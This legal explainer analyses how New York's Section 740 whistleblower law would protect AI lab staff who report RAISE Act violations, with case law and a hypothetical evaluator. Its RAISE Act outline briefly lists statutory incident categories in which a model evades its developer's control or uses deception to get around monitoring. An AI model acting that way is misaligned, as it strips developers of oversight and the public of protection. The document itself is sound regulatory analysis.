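# New York Labor Law Section 740 and AI Lab Employees Who Report Safety Concerns

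## What Section 740 and the RAISE Act each provide

Section 740 of the New York Labor Law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting conduct that they reasonably believe is illegal or a danger to the public. The state legislature enacted it in 1984, and a broader version took effect in January 2022. It covers employers in every industry and does not mention artificial intelligence. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a separate New York statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes safety and disclosure duties on companies that train the most powerful AI models and allows the state's Attorney General to sue the largest of these companies for penalties.

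Some of these duties are hard to police from outside a company. If a developer describes a safety test it never ran, there is little public evidence of this, and its own staff are the people most likely to notice. Section 740 can protect an employee from being fired for taking that information to the Attorney General, but the employee needs reasonable grounds for believing that the company broke the law or endangered the public. In most cases, the employee must also have first tried to raise the matter with a supervisor and given the company a reasonable chance to correct it. To enforce this protection, the employee must sue within two years of the retaliation. No court appears to have applied Section 740 to a report about AI safety, so this account relies on the wording of the statute and, where the wording is open, on decisions from other industries.

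### At-will employment in New York

Most private-sector workers in the United States are employed "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a statute forbids it. Courts in many states let workers sue when a dismissal violates public policy, for instance when an employer fires someone for exposing a crime. New York's courts have refused to do this. Sanford Heisler, a law firm that welcomed the later reform of Section 740 as good for workers, notes that the state lagged behind others on this even though New York City has some of the country's most employee-friendly discrimination law.

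The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, held in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983) that state common law gives a dismissed at-will employee no claim for wrongful discharge. In *Lobosco v. New York Telephone* (2001), it confirmed that this rule has no exception for an employee who exposes the employer's illegal activities. According to a later decision on the New York Courts website, which traces the at-will rule to an 1895 case, only a constitutional requirement, a statute or a contract limits the rule.

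*Sullivan v Harnisch* (2012), a case from the financial industry, comes closest to the position of a safety researcher. Joseph Sullivan, the compliance officer of a hedge fund, alleged that the firm fired him after a dispute with its chief executive. He argued that securities firms and their compliance officers have special legal and ethical duties, so courts should let compliance officers sue when they are fired for objecting to misconduct. The Court of Appeals declined to make that exception. It stressed that Sullivan was not a full-time compliance officer, since he held four other titles at the firm, including chief operating officer. A full-time AI evaluator could point to that difference, but would still face the general rule that an employee without a contract that limits dismissal can sue over a firing only if a statute allows it.

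### Section 740 before 2022

For most of its history, Section 740 was a poor substitute for the missing common-law claim. The version in force until January 25, 2022, which appears in Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021), protected a worker who disclosed a practice only if the practice violated a law, rule or regulation and the violation created "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The only other disclosures it protected were those about health care fraud, which the legislature added in 2006.

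*Testimony of Miriam F. Clark for National Employment Lawyers Association/New York* described the effects to state lawmakers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Clark chaired the legislative committee of the association, whose roughly 350 New York lawyers mainly represent employees. She was advocating reform, but the court decisions she relied on support her account. In *Leibowitz v. Bank Leumi Trust Co.* (1989), the court held that the bank could dismiss an employee who had complained of unlawful financial practices, because the practices did not affect public health or safety. A federal court reached the same result that year for allegations of fraud at the tire maker Firestone.

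The second obstacle was that a worker had to prove the employer had actually broken the law. A reasonable suspicion that turned out to be wrong, or that nobody could confirm, gave no protection. Clark's example was *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996). A physicist at the Knolls atomic power laboratory made preliminary calculations and concluded that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to trigger a mandatory report to the federal government. His employer prevented the further investigation needed to confirm this. He reported his concern to the government anyway and lost his job. The Court of Appeals held the dismissal lawful because he could not prove that the radiation levels were excessive.

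People who test AI models can face the same difficulty as the physicist. An evaluator may see one set of results and one published document, while another team holds the records that would show whether the two match. Under the rule in *Bordell*, an employer could stop an employee's inquiry and then win because it was incomplete.

Until late 2019, a third provision discouraged even workers with strong cases from suing under Section 740. Filing suit waived every other right and remedy the worker had, whether under a contract, a collective bargaining agreement, another statute or the common law. A worker with both a whistleblower claim and a discrimination claim had to choose one without knowing which would succeed. The legislature removed this waiver through the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A375* (2019), a one-sentence amendment whose sponsors had introduced it in three earlier sessions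 and described it as removing a disincentive for whistleblowers. It took effect on December 20, 2019, two years before the larger reform. Pospis Law's *Court Rejects Argument That Assertion of State Law Whistleblower Claim Waives Discriminatory* (2020) excerpts a July 1, 2020 decision in which a court rejected an employer's argument that a worker's whistleblower claim had waived his discrimination claims. The court noted that neither side had taken account of the amendment.

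### The 2021 amendment

The larger reform was Senate Bill 4394-A, which Senator Jessica Ramos and five colleagues introduced in February 2021, with an Assembly companion, A. 5144-A. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2021, as Chapter 522 of that year's laws. It took effect 90 days later, on January 26, 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. According to the law firm Proskauer, all earlier attempts to widen the section had failed except the 2019 repeal.

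The sponsors gave their reasons for the bill in a memorandum, which the lawyer's blog post *New York Whistleblower Protection* (2021) reproduces. They called the existing law "restrictive" and pointed out that a worker could report anything from sexual harassment to tax evasion and still have no protection, because such offenses do not directly endanger public health. They also objected that private employees had to prove a violation, while New York's Civil Service Law had since 1986 protected public employees who reasonably believed they were reporting one. The memorandum also mentions employers who blacklist former staff across an industry, companies that misclassify employees as contractors, and safety complaints during the pandemic. Hochul's announcement, which Vote Smart preserves as *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees From Retaliation*, also tied the bill to the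 pandemic and presented worker protection as part of the state's economic recovery.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021) prints the deleted and the added words side by side. The main differences are these:

| Point | Until January 25, 2022 | Since January 26, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Actual violation of law | Reasonable belief |
| Type of conduct | Violation that also endangers public health or safety, or health care fraud | Any violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
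| Workers | Employees; contractor status is a defense for the employer | Employees, former employees and individual independent contractors |
| Retaliation | Dismissal, suspension, demotion and other adverse employment action | Also threats, harm to a former employee's job prospects, and reports to immigration authorities |
| Notice to a supervisor before going to a public body | Always necessary | Good-faith effort necessary, with five exceptions |
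| Time limit for suing | One year | Two years |
| Jury trial | No right in the text | Right for both parties |
| Remedies | Injunction, reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, legal costs | The same, with front pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and punitive damages added |

The most consequential edit to Section 740 may be the "or" that now separates illegality from danger, since the old text required both. An employee can now report a false statement in a regulatory document without showing that it endangered anyone. An employee who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to the public is also protected, even if no statute forbids what the company is doing. Both routes matter for AI, where specific legal duties are few and new.

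On either route, the employee must show a reasonable belief, and a physicist in Bordell's position could now argue that his calculations met that standard. Courts have begun to rule on how much evidence makes a belief reasonable. The protection also applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", so an employer cannot argue that a safety tester who reports a failed test was only doing the job and was therefore not blowing the whistle.

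The amended Section 740 also protects independent contractors and former employees. Under the old text, an employer could defeat a claim by showing that the worker was an independent contractor, and the definition of an employee did not mention people who had already left. The new text also counts interference with a former employee's next job as retaliation. Goldberg Segalla's *New York Expands Protections Under Whistleblower Law*, written for employers, suggested that companies consider confirming only dates of employment and job titles when another firm asks for a reference. There are few large AI developers, so a bad reference from a former employer could make it much harder for a researcher to find another job in the field.

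Section 740 still requires workers to approach their employer before they disclose to a "public body", but the requirement is now weaker. The term covers legislatures, courts, agencies, prosecutors and similar authorities, including the Attorney General's office. Under the old text, a worker who skipped the supervisor lost protection for the outside report, whatever the reason. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, requires only a good-faith effort to notify the employer and waives even that in five situations. These include an imminent and serious danger to the public, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows about the conduct and will not correct it.

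The added remedies make retaliation more expensive for the employer. Front pay compensates a worker for lost future earnings. A court can award it instead of reinstating the worker, which suits cases where the worker and employer can no longer work together. Punitive damages are available for a violation that was "willful, malicious or wanton". The sponsors' memorandum mentioned only "malicious or wanton" conduct, but the enacted text binds courts.

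An employer still has a defense if it acted for reasons other than the worker's report, and a court may still order the worker to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

### The RAISE Act in outline

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers would make in the new year. She signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one whose definitions are much closer to those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

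The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bases coverage on computing power and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, along with the Empire AI research consortium.

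Most of the duties concern what the Act calls catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form.

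A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes in detail how it handles these risks. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must implement and comply with the framework, so skipping a promised step breaks state law even if no statute separately requires that step. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

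Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include this information in a longer document, such as the "system card" that AI companies already tend to publish with a model. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

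The Act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks either. The ban does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Other information goes to the government and stays out of public view. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the DFS office, receives reports of critical safety incidents, of which the Act lists four kinds:

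- access to, tampering with or theft of model weights, without authorization, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

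A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. California allows 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the DFS office, and the Act does not exclude a developer's own employees from doing so.

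Large developers must also send the DFS office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless the office agrees to another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from New York's public records law, so an employee may be one of the few people outside the government who could tell that a summary was incomplete.

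The Attorney General is the main enforcer and can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The DFS office can write regulations and can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating in New York without filing a required statement about its ownership and contacts, or for leaving false information in that statement uncorrected. The Act creates no private right of action, so an employee who discovers a violation cannot sue over the violation itself. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's 2026 index of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* protects employees who report violations, although earlier drafts of the bill contained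 a clause on employees.

Section 740 defines "law, rule or regulation" to include any duly enacted state statute, which will cover the RAISE Act once it is in force on January 1, 2027. On the plain wording of both texts, an employee who reasonably believes that a developer has violated the RAISE Act can therefore rely on Section 740. The RAISE Act also provides that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, which makes it difficult for a developer to argue that the Act displaced Section 740 because it is newer and more specific.

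### An evaluation researcher in Manhattan

A hypothetical case shows how the two statutes would apply together. An evaluation researcher in the Manhattan office of a large frontier developer tests models for dangerous capabilities before release. The researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $200,000 a year in equity. In early 2027, the developer releases a new model and publishes the transparency report that the RAISE Act requires. The report describes an assessment of whether the released model could help someone make a biological weapon and summarizes the results. The researcher finds that the company tested only an earlier version of the model.

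The passage could violate several duties under the RAISE Act. A transparency report has to summarize the assessments of the model that the company is releasing, so a summary of tests on a different version may not comply. The passage may also be a materially false or misleading statement about the management of catastrophic risk, since the Act lists help with biological weapons among those risks. If the company's framework promises a new assessment before each release, the company has also departed from its framework. The developer could respond that the two versions were so similar that the earlier results held for both, or that whoever wrote the passage made an honest and reasonable mistake.

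Under Section 740 as it stood in 2021, the researcher would probably have had no protection. The researcher would have had to prove that the report actually violated the law, even though the company held the testing records, and that the violation created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Today the statute covers the disclosure if the researcher reasonably believes there was a violation. If the company responds by dismissing the researcher, the researcher stands to lose half a million dollars a year. Two-fifths of that is equity, for which the researcher may have separate claims under the employment contract or the terms of the stock grant. Before December 2019, suing under Section 740 would have meant giving up those claims.

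## Which workers and employers Section 740 covers

Section 740 protects an "employee" from retaliation by an "employer" and defines both terms. The evaluation researcher in Manhattan easily fits the definitions. Other people who work on the same model may not, such as a tester at an outside firm or a colleague in San Francisco. The definitions cover most questions about the type of worker, but not where the work takes place. The answer to that question has to come from court decisions, most of which concern other employment statutes.

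### Employers

The text of Section 740 on the New York State Senate website defines an employer as any person, firm, partnership, institution, corporation or association with at least one employee. The definition sets no threshold for revenue or computing power, so the law also applies to small AI start-ups, staffing agencies and firms that test models for others. It also does not require the employer to have its headquarters or an office in New York.

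Section 740 may leave a gap for corporate groups, because it has no rule that treats affiliates as one employer. If a subsidiary employs the Manhattan researcher and the parent company publishes the transparency report, the developer could argue that the false statement was the parent's conduct and that Section 740 protects only reports about the employer. The researcher would answer that the parent was also an employer because it controlled the work.

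Courts resolve such disputes by asking who controlled the worker in practice. In *Emilio Garcia v. Roc Nation LLC*, the federal judge Gregory Woods (2025) applied this test to a lawsuit by a cameraman for the rapper Megan Thee Stallion. Garcia alleged that he lost his job within weeks of complaining about unpaid wages. He sued the rapper, two of her companies and Roc Nation under Section 740 and several other statutes. To decide whether Roc Nation was a joint employer, Woods considered whether it could hire and fire Garcia, supervise his schedule or conditions, set his pay and keep his employment records. No single factor is decisive, and less formal control can also be enough. Garcia alleged that Roc Nation's chief executive changed the basis of his pay and that the company told him it no longer needed his services. Woods found these allegations sufficient for the case to continue, at a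 stage when a court must accept them as true.

### Employees, contractors and founders

An employee is an individual who performs services under an employer's control and direction "for wages or other remuneration". This definition covers staff researchers at any level. Its wording also covers a research fellow with a stipend or an engineer paid mostly in stock. It does not cover job applicants or unpaid volunteers who look for flaws in a model.

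The definition of employee includes former employees, so a researcher who resigns over a false transparency report and writes to the Attorney General a month later is still protected against retaliation by the old employer. Section 740 probably does not cover a different AI company that refuses to hire the researcher because of that letter, since that company never employed the researcher.

Section 740 covers independent contractors who are natural persons, do work that furthers the employer's business and are not employers themselves. A virologist whom a developer pays for three weeks to write test questions about pathogens would meet these conditions. A consultant with two paid assistants would not qualify, because the consultant is an employer. The statute does not specify whether a contractor who bills through a one-person company counts as a natural person.

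A worker can be an employee even if the contract says otherwise. The companies in the Roc Nation case had classified Garcia as an independent contractor, but he alleged that he worked full time, initially for a flat $4,000 a month, had to be available at all hours and could not take other clients. Woods held that these facts, if true, could make him an employee. New York courts look at whether workers choose their own hours, may work for others, receive benefits, are on the payroll and have a fixed schedule. The consultant with two assistants might therefore still qualify as an employee if the developer directed the work closely.

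Moving from one category to the other does not end a worker's protection. Chinn and Lamparello (2024), in *Financial Services Roundtable*, describe *Collison v. WANDRD* (2024), in which a customer service contractor later took a staff job in financial management at the same company. He raised concerns about its sales tax filings and eventually lost his job. A federal court refused to dismiss his retaliation claim.

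An agency employs the staff it supplies to a developer, but the conduct they report is likely to be the developer's. They would need to show that the developer is also their employer. A developer that assigns their daily tasks, approves their hours and can end the placement has much of the control that courts look for.

Whether Section 740 covers founders and directors depends on whether they work "under the control and direction of an employer". A founder who draws a salary and answers to a chief executive could meet this test. An outside director who only attends board meetings probably could not, because directors oversee the company and do not work under its direction. Lawmakers removed from the RAISE Act a section on employees that would have explicitly covered corporate officers, contractors and subcontractors, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*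 (2026). Section 740 does not mention officers or subcontractors.

New York trial judge Mary Rosado (2025) left open whether an alleged co-founder was an employee in *Batayneh v Reunited Clothing, LLC*. Linda Batayneh, a production associate at a clothing company, alleged that its chief executive told her not to return from pregnancy leave because her sister had accused him of fraud. The sister was allegedly a co-founder, part-owner and chief creative officer, and the company objected that Batayneh had not shown that her sister was an employee. Rosado dismissed the case instead on the ground that financial fraud does not endanger public health. She applied the test from before 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the current text of Section 740.

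Rosado also concluded that Section 740 can protect a close relative whom an employer punishes to hurt a whistleblower. Both sides had conceded there was no precedent on this, so she took the rule from a US Supreme Court decision on federal discrimination law. If the Manhattan researcher's spouse worked for the same developer and was fired in retaliation, the spouse could cite Rosado's decision, although it does not bind other judges.

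### Employees of outside testing firms

Some AI developers hire outside firms to test their models. A tester at such a firm may know that the developer's transparency report exaggerates the firm's role or omits the worst test results. The tester is an employee and the firm is an employer, but Section 740 protects the disclosure of an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and this conduct is the developer's. The same limit applies to workers who testify about conduct or refuse to take part in it. No court appears to have decided whether the current text protects an employee who reports another company's conduct.

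The tester could overcome this by showing that the developer was a joint employer. That is hard if the testing firm hires, pays and supervises its own staff, and easier if the tester spends months in the developer's office under its managers. The tester could also report the testing firm's own conduct, such as approving a summary it knew to be false. But the RAISE Act's ban on false statements applies only to developers, so the tester would need reasonable grounds to believe that the firm had broken some other law or had itself endangered the public.

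A freelance evaluator whom the developer engages directly does not have this problem, because the developer is the employer. The testing firm itself has no protection if the developer ends its contract, because a company cannot be an employee. A firm that depends on a few large developers may therefore have a commercial reason to discourage its staff from reporting them.

### Work outside New York

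Although the RAISE Act can apply to a developer in San Francisco, Section 740 does not automatically protect that developer's staff. An employee in California may be unable to sue under Section 740 even with evidence of a clear violation of New York law.

New York courts are reluctant to apply state employment statutes to work done in other states. In *Rodriguez v. KGA Inc* (2017), the New York Appellate Division rejected workers' claims under the state's wage laws for labor performed entirely outside New York, because those laws did not expressly apply there. Section 740 also has no provision that expressly covers work outside the state.

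Section 740 allows a worker to sue in the county where the retaliation occurred, where the worker lives or where the employer has its principal place of business. This clause covers only an "action authorized by this section", so it determines which court hears a claim without extending the right to sue to more workers. An employee in California could argue that the option to sue where the employer is based opens the courts to anyone who works for a New York company. But that option has a purpose even if Section 740 stops at the state line, since a worker in Buffalo may have an employer with headquarters in Manhattan.

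The most useful appellate ruling concerns Section 215 of the Labor Law, which forbids retaliation against workers who complain about violations of the Labor Law itself. In *Kingston v. International Business Machines Corporation*, decided in October 2020 and reproduced on FindLaw, one of the plaintiffs, Michael Lee, worked from a home office in Texas. His managers and most of his clients were in New York, and he traveled there two or three times a year for two or three days. The court still dismissed his retaliation claim because it rested "almost exclusively on work performed outside of this State".

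Woods considered the same objection in the Roc Nation case, which involved Section 740 itself. The worker, Garcia, lived in Texas and traveled constantly, but he worked in New York at least once a month and sometimes stayed for weeks. The companies had their principal places of business in California and Florida. Woods refused to dismiss the claim, since Garcia had worked in New York consistently and lost that work when the job ended. He treated the issue as one of choice of law, meaning which state's law should govern a dispute with links to several states. That depends heavily on the facts, so he thought it was too early to rule. The decision offers only modest support to people who divide their time between states, because Woods let the claim continue without finding that Section 740 applied, and he dealt with Sections 215 and 740 together.

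New York's state and city human rights laws, which forbid discrimination and retaliation for opposing it, have their own test for nonresidents, who must either work in New York or feel the impact of the employer's conduct there. In *Syeed v. Bloomberg* (2024), the Court of Appeals held that nonresidents who seek jobs in New York can meet this test, as Simpson Thacher's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2024) explains. Workforce Bulletin's *New York’s Anti-Discrimination Laws Do Not Protect Out-of-State Remote Workers* describes a woman who joined a New York City company in July 2020 but, because of the pandemic, worked only from her home in New Jersey. A federal court dismissed her claims under the New York laws.

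The law can cover some of a worker's claims but not others. In *Smith v. Vera Institute of Justice* (2023, reproduced on AnyLaw), a man who worked mainly from Maryland sued an employer with an office in New York City. A magistrate judge recommended that his race discrimination claim continue, because a manager had refused him a promotion at a meeting in that office. The judge recommended dismissing his retaliation claims, which concerned emails, video calls and a termination that reached him in Maryland, but letting him add facts to support them.

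It is unclear whether this impact test applies to Section 740. According to a research memo from Alexi, a legal software vendor, courts have confined the test to the human rights laws. The memo describes a Labor Law case in which a federal judge treated the place of work as crucial and disregarded the plaintiff's home in New York. That approach would rule out a Section 740 claim by someone who worked elsewhere and only felt the effects of a dismissal in New York.

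The law of an employee's home state may also not protect them when they work remotely. Pospis Law's *NY Appellate Division, First Department Affirms Dismissal of NJLAD Claim* (2024) excerpts a ruling on a man who was hired in 2017 for a New York organization's New York office and began working from his New Jersey home in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The court held that he could not use New Jersey's whistleblower law because he had not alleged that he worked in New Jersey in the sense the law required. The New York State Bar Association's *How Antidiscrimination Laws Apply to Employees Who Work Remotely* leaves open whether the human rights laws cover employees who are expected to work in person at a New York office but have not yet started there.

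### Choice-of-law clauses

An employment contract with a company headquartered in California may well say that California law governs it. Section 740 does not address such clauses, and no court decision appears to settle how they affect a claim under it. A clause that covers only the interpretation of the contract should not affect a statutory claim. If the clause covers every dispute arising from the employment, the company can argue that a New York employee has to rely on California's whistleblower laws. The employee could reply that a private contract should not remove a protection the legislature gave to New York workers.

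A contract clause that selects New York law would probably help an employee in another state less than it seems to. New York law includes the limits on Section 740, so a court could apply the statute and still find that it does not cover the employee's work. A promise in the contract not to retaliate would be more useful, because the employee could enforce it as a contract term. Section 740 expressly preserves rights under employment contracts.

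### Four workers at one developer

For most AI lab employees, the simplest way to be protected is to work in a New York office. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in New York City. Once the RAISE Act is in force, every large frontier developer must list the address of each New York office in its disclosure statement, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Cooley notes that the regulator must also publish a list of the developers that file.

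The evaluation researcher, who works full time in Manhattan, has the strongest claim of the four. That claim should survive even if the developer has its headquarters in California and a manager there decides on the dismissal. The manager's location might also give the researcher a claim under California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. Woods allowed Garcia to sue under that statute because Garcia alleged that managers in California had decided to dismiss him. Coverage under the California statute depends on where the employer retaliated, while coverage under the New York decisions depends mostly on where the employee worked.

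A colleague in San Francisco who works on the same evaluation and knows the same facts probably cannot sue under Section 740. If courts follow the ruling on Lee, a few short trips to Manhattan each year would not change this. Working there for a week every month might, given the reasoning in the Roc Nation case. The colleague's main protection is Section 1102.5, and SB 53 also protects a narrower class of employees.

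The third worker lives in Brooklyn and works from home for a team in San Francisco. Section 740 probably applies because the work takes place in New York, the reverse of Lee's situation. The developer would have a better defense if it had hired the worker for its San Francisco office and the stay in Brooklyn were temporary, because it could compare the case to that of the man in New Jersey. A notice of Section 740 rights from the employer would not prove that the worker is covered, since employers may send it routinely. An article on JD Supra advises companies to email it to fully remote employees during onboarding.

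An employee in London who ran part of the evaluation has the weakest claim. The magistrate judge in the Vera Institute case cited a decision against a worker who had been in Berlin throughout. The court in the Berlin worker's case reasoned that even if the employer had acted in New York, the worker did not feel the impact there. That decision concerned the human rights laws, but a test based on the place of work would lead to the same result. The London employee would have to look to British employment law for protection.

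All four workers can still send information to the Attorney General, because Section 740 limits only who can sue over retaliation. Whether the RAISE Act applies depends on the model, so evidence from London about a model that New Yorkers use can be as relevant as evidence from Manhattan. But the London employee would lack New York's protection against dismissal, and any duty of confidentiality in the employment contract would still matter.

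## Which safety concerns qualify for protection

Section 740 protects a covered worker only if the worker reasonably believes that an activity, policy or practice of the employer either violates a law, rule or regulation or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the same test applies to people who report to a supervisor or a public body, give information to an official investigation, or refuse to take part in the conduct.

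An evaluator who finds a false statement in a transparency report could rely on the illegality ground. The danger ground matters most to someone who thinks a model is unsafe even though the company has kept all its published promises. That person may have no violation to report, because the RAISE Act has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model.

### From actual violation to reasonable belief

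*Bordell v. General Electric Co.* (1996), a New York Court of Appeals case, shows how strict the old law was. A General Electric physicist suspected that colleagues had received too much radiation. He went to his superiors first, and contacted the federal Department of Energy only when he was not satisfied with their response. General Electric suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that. In court he conceded that the company had broken no rule, but argued that Section 740 should protect an employee who reasonably believed it had.

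The Court of Appeals ruled that private employees had to prove an actual violation, not just a reasonable belief that one had occurred. It reasoned that in 1986 lawmakers had extended protection to public employees who reasonably believed they were disclosing improper conduct, but had made no similar change to Section 740. According to Kauff McGuire & Margolis' *New York Appellate Courts Rule on “Whistleblower” Law* (1995), the appeals court below had also found that the legislature had rejected a reasonable-belief standard, though it accepted that such a standard would encourage more reports about health and safety.

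The 2021 amendment adopted that standard, and two later cases show its effect. In *Spiegel* (2024), a hotel worker had complained that windows lacked safety bars, that flammable materials blocked a fire exit and that the hotel had no permits for construction work. He could not prove an actual violation. The First Department, the state appeals court for Manhattan and the Bronx, said his claim would have failed under the old text, in a ruling excerpted in Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024). The court applied the new text retroactively and revived the case.

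A federal court refused to apply the amendment retroactively in *Accettola v. He* (2025), whose plaintiff had disclosed information about her employers' pandemic relief loans. The court applied the old standard and found no link between the loans and public health or safety, according to the law firm Carter Ledyard (2025). The disagreement over retroactivity concerns only events before January 26, 2022, so it should not affect anyone who reports a violation of the RAISE Act. But some recent decisions still apply the old rule. In *Clendenin v VOA of America*, for example, the Appellate Division, First Department (2023) noted that the amendment took effect well after the plaintiff had complained and sued.

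### What makes a belief reasonable

Section 740 does not define "reasonably believes", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022). The firm adds that at least one New York court looked for a "good faith, reasonable basis" when interpreting similar wording in the law for public employees. On that reading, a worker must sincerely believe that the employer is breaking the law, and the facts the worker knows must support that belief.

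Courts have so far applied the standard mostly at an early stage, when they must accept the worker's account as true. In May 2026, a New York trial court let a claim against Koneksa Health continue, brought by an employee who lost their job after complaining about the spiking of female employees' drinks. Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026) excerpts the decision, which confirms that the employee need not have reported an actual violation.

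Two decisions by Paul Goetz, a Manhattan trial judge, give a better idea of which concerns qualify. In the first, *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (Goetz, 2025), he dismissed the claim of Nicole Cueto, who was fired fifteen days after complaining in January 2024 that her manager was coughing in the office without a mask. Cueto argued that she believed the company was violating COVID-19 rules, but New York's emergency orders had expired in June 2021. Goetz accepted that such a belief might have been reasonable in April 2020, but wrote that in 2024 it "stretches credulity".

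The second decision, Goetz (2026), in *Azhar v BlackRock Inc*, went the other way. Hamdan Azhar, an employee of the asset manager BlackRock, helped choose a vendor for a software project. He alleged that a supervisor added a new scoring category, announced that Rightpoint had scored best in it, and gave Rightpoint the contract without disclosing that her husband was a managing director there. After learning of the connection, Azhar told another supervisor that he considered it an illegal conflict of interest. He lost his job within about a week.

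BlackRock argued that the contract was lawful and that Azhar's belief was unreasonable. Goetz answered that the new text does not require an actual violation. He thought it plausible that an employee of a financial institution would believe self-dealing rules covered the relationship, and left the question of reasonableness for later in the case. An employee of a frontier developer could make a similar argument after January 1, 2027, because the industry will then have a statute about false safety statements, which makes it reasonable to suspect that such a statement is illegal.

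The worker probably does not need to have seen the violation in person. In *Rodgers v. Lenox Hill Hospital* (1995), the hospital argued that the head of its ambulance department lacked first-hand knowledge of the mistakes he had investigated. The court found that neither Section 740 nor earlier decisions required it, according to Kauff McGuire & Margolis. But the court also distinguished his case from *Bordell*, where the physicist had only an "uncorroborated preliminary opinion". That distinction arose under the old law, but it could still influence a judge deciding whether a belief was reasonable. An AI evaluator who has read the test logs is therefore in a better position than one who has only heard a rumor about them.

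Delay can also count against a worker. In *Pardo v. Tomas Infernuso DVM, P.C.* (2024), a veterinarian alleged that her clinic let unlicensed staff give drugs to animals and kept poor records of the painkiller fentanyl. The clinic argued that she could not have believed this was illegal, because she did not immediately investigate, correct or report it. Federal judge Natasha Merle rejected the argument, but only because the complaint described several concerns that the veterinarian had raised immediately. An AI company could use the same argument against an employee who knew about a false report for a year and complained only after a bad performance review.

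None of these rulings shows what a jury would accept after hearing both sides. No court has interpreted the RAISE Act's terms, which adds further uncertainty. This should help workers at first, since it is hard to call a layperson's reading of the statute unreasonable when lawyers still disagree about it. But if the company's lawyers show the researcher new records that resolve the discrepancy, a report that ignores those records is harder to defend.

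### How precisely a worker must identify the law

In *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014), the Court of Appeals held that a complaint under Section 740 need not name the law that the employer violated, but must identify the activities, policies or practices at issue. The employer can then demand the names of the laws in a bill of particulars, a document detailing the claim. *Bergstein Ullrich prevail in state law* (2014), a Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog post by the plaintiff's lawyers, notes that the state health department had sanctioned the employer and that New York City's fire department had issued three violations, which made the allegations more credible.

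Merle applied the same rule to the amended text. The clinic challenged the veterinarian's citations to three laws, but Merle held that she had not needed to cite any. The rule on describing the conduct is stricter. In the BlackRock case, Azhar had also complained about discrimination against Muslim colleagues, but Goetz dismissed that part of the case because Azhar did not describe what had happened to them.

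The worker may still have to name a law later in the case. National Law Review's *Updates New York Whistleblower Law Expansions During COVID-19* describes a plaintiff who lost before trial because she had not identified the violation. The decision has limited value for AI workers because the phrase at issue, "law, rule, regulation, or declaratory ruling", matches a separate statute for health care employees. Even so, a Section 740 claim based on illegality is unlikely to reach a verdict unless the worker names a law.

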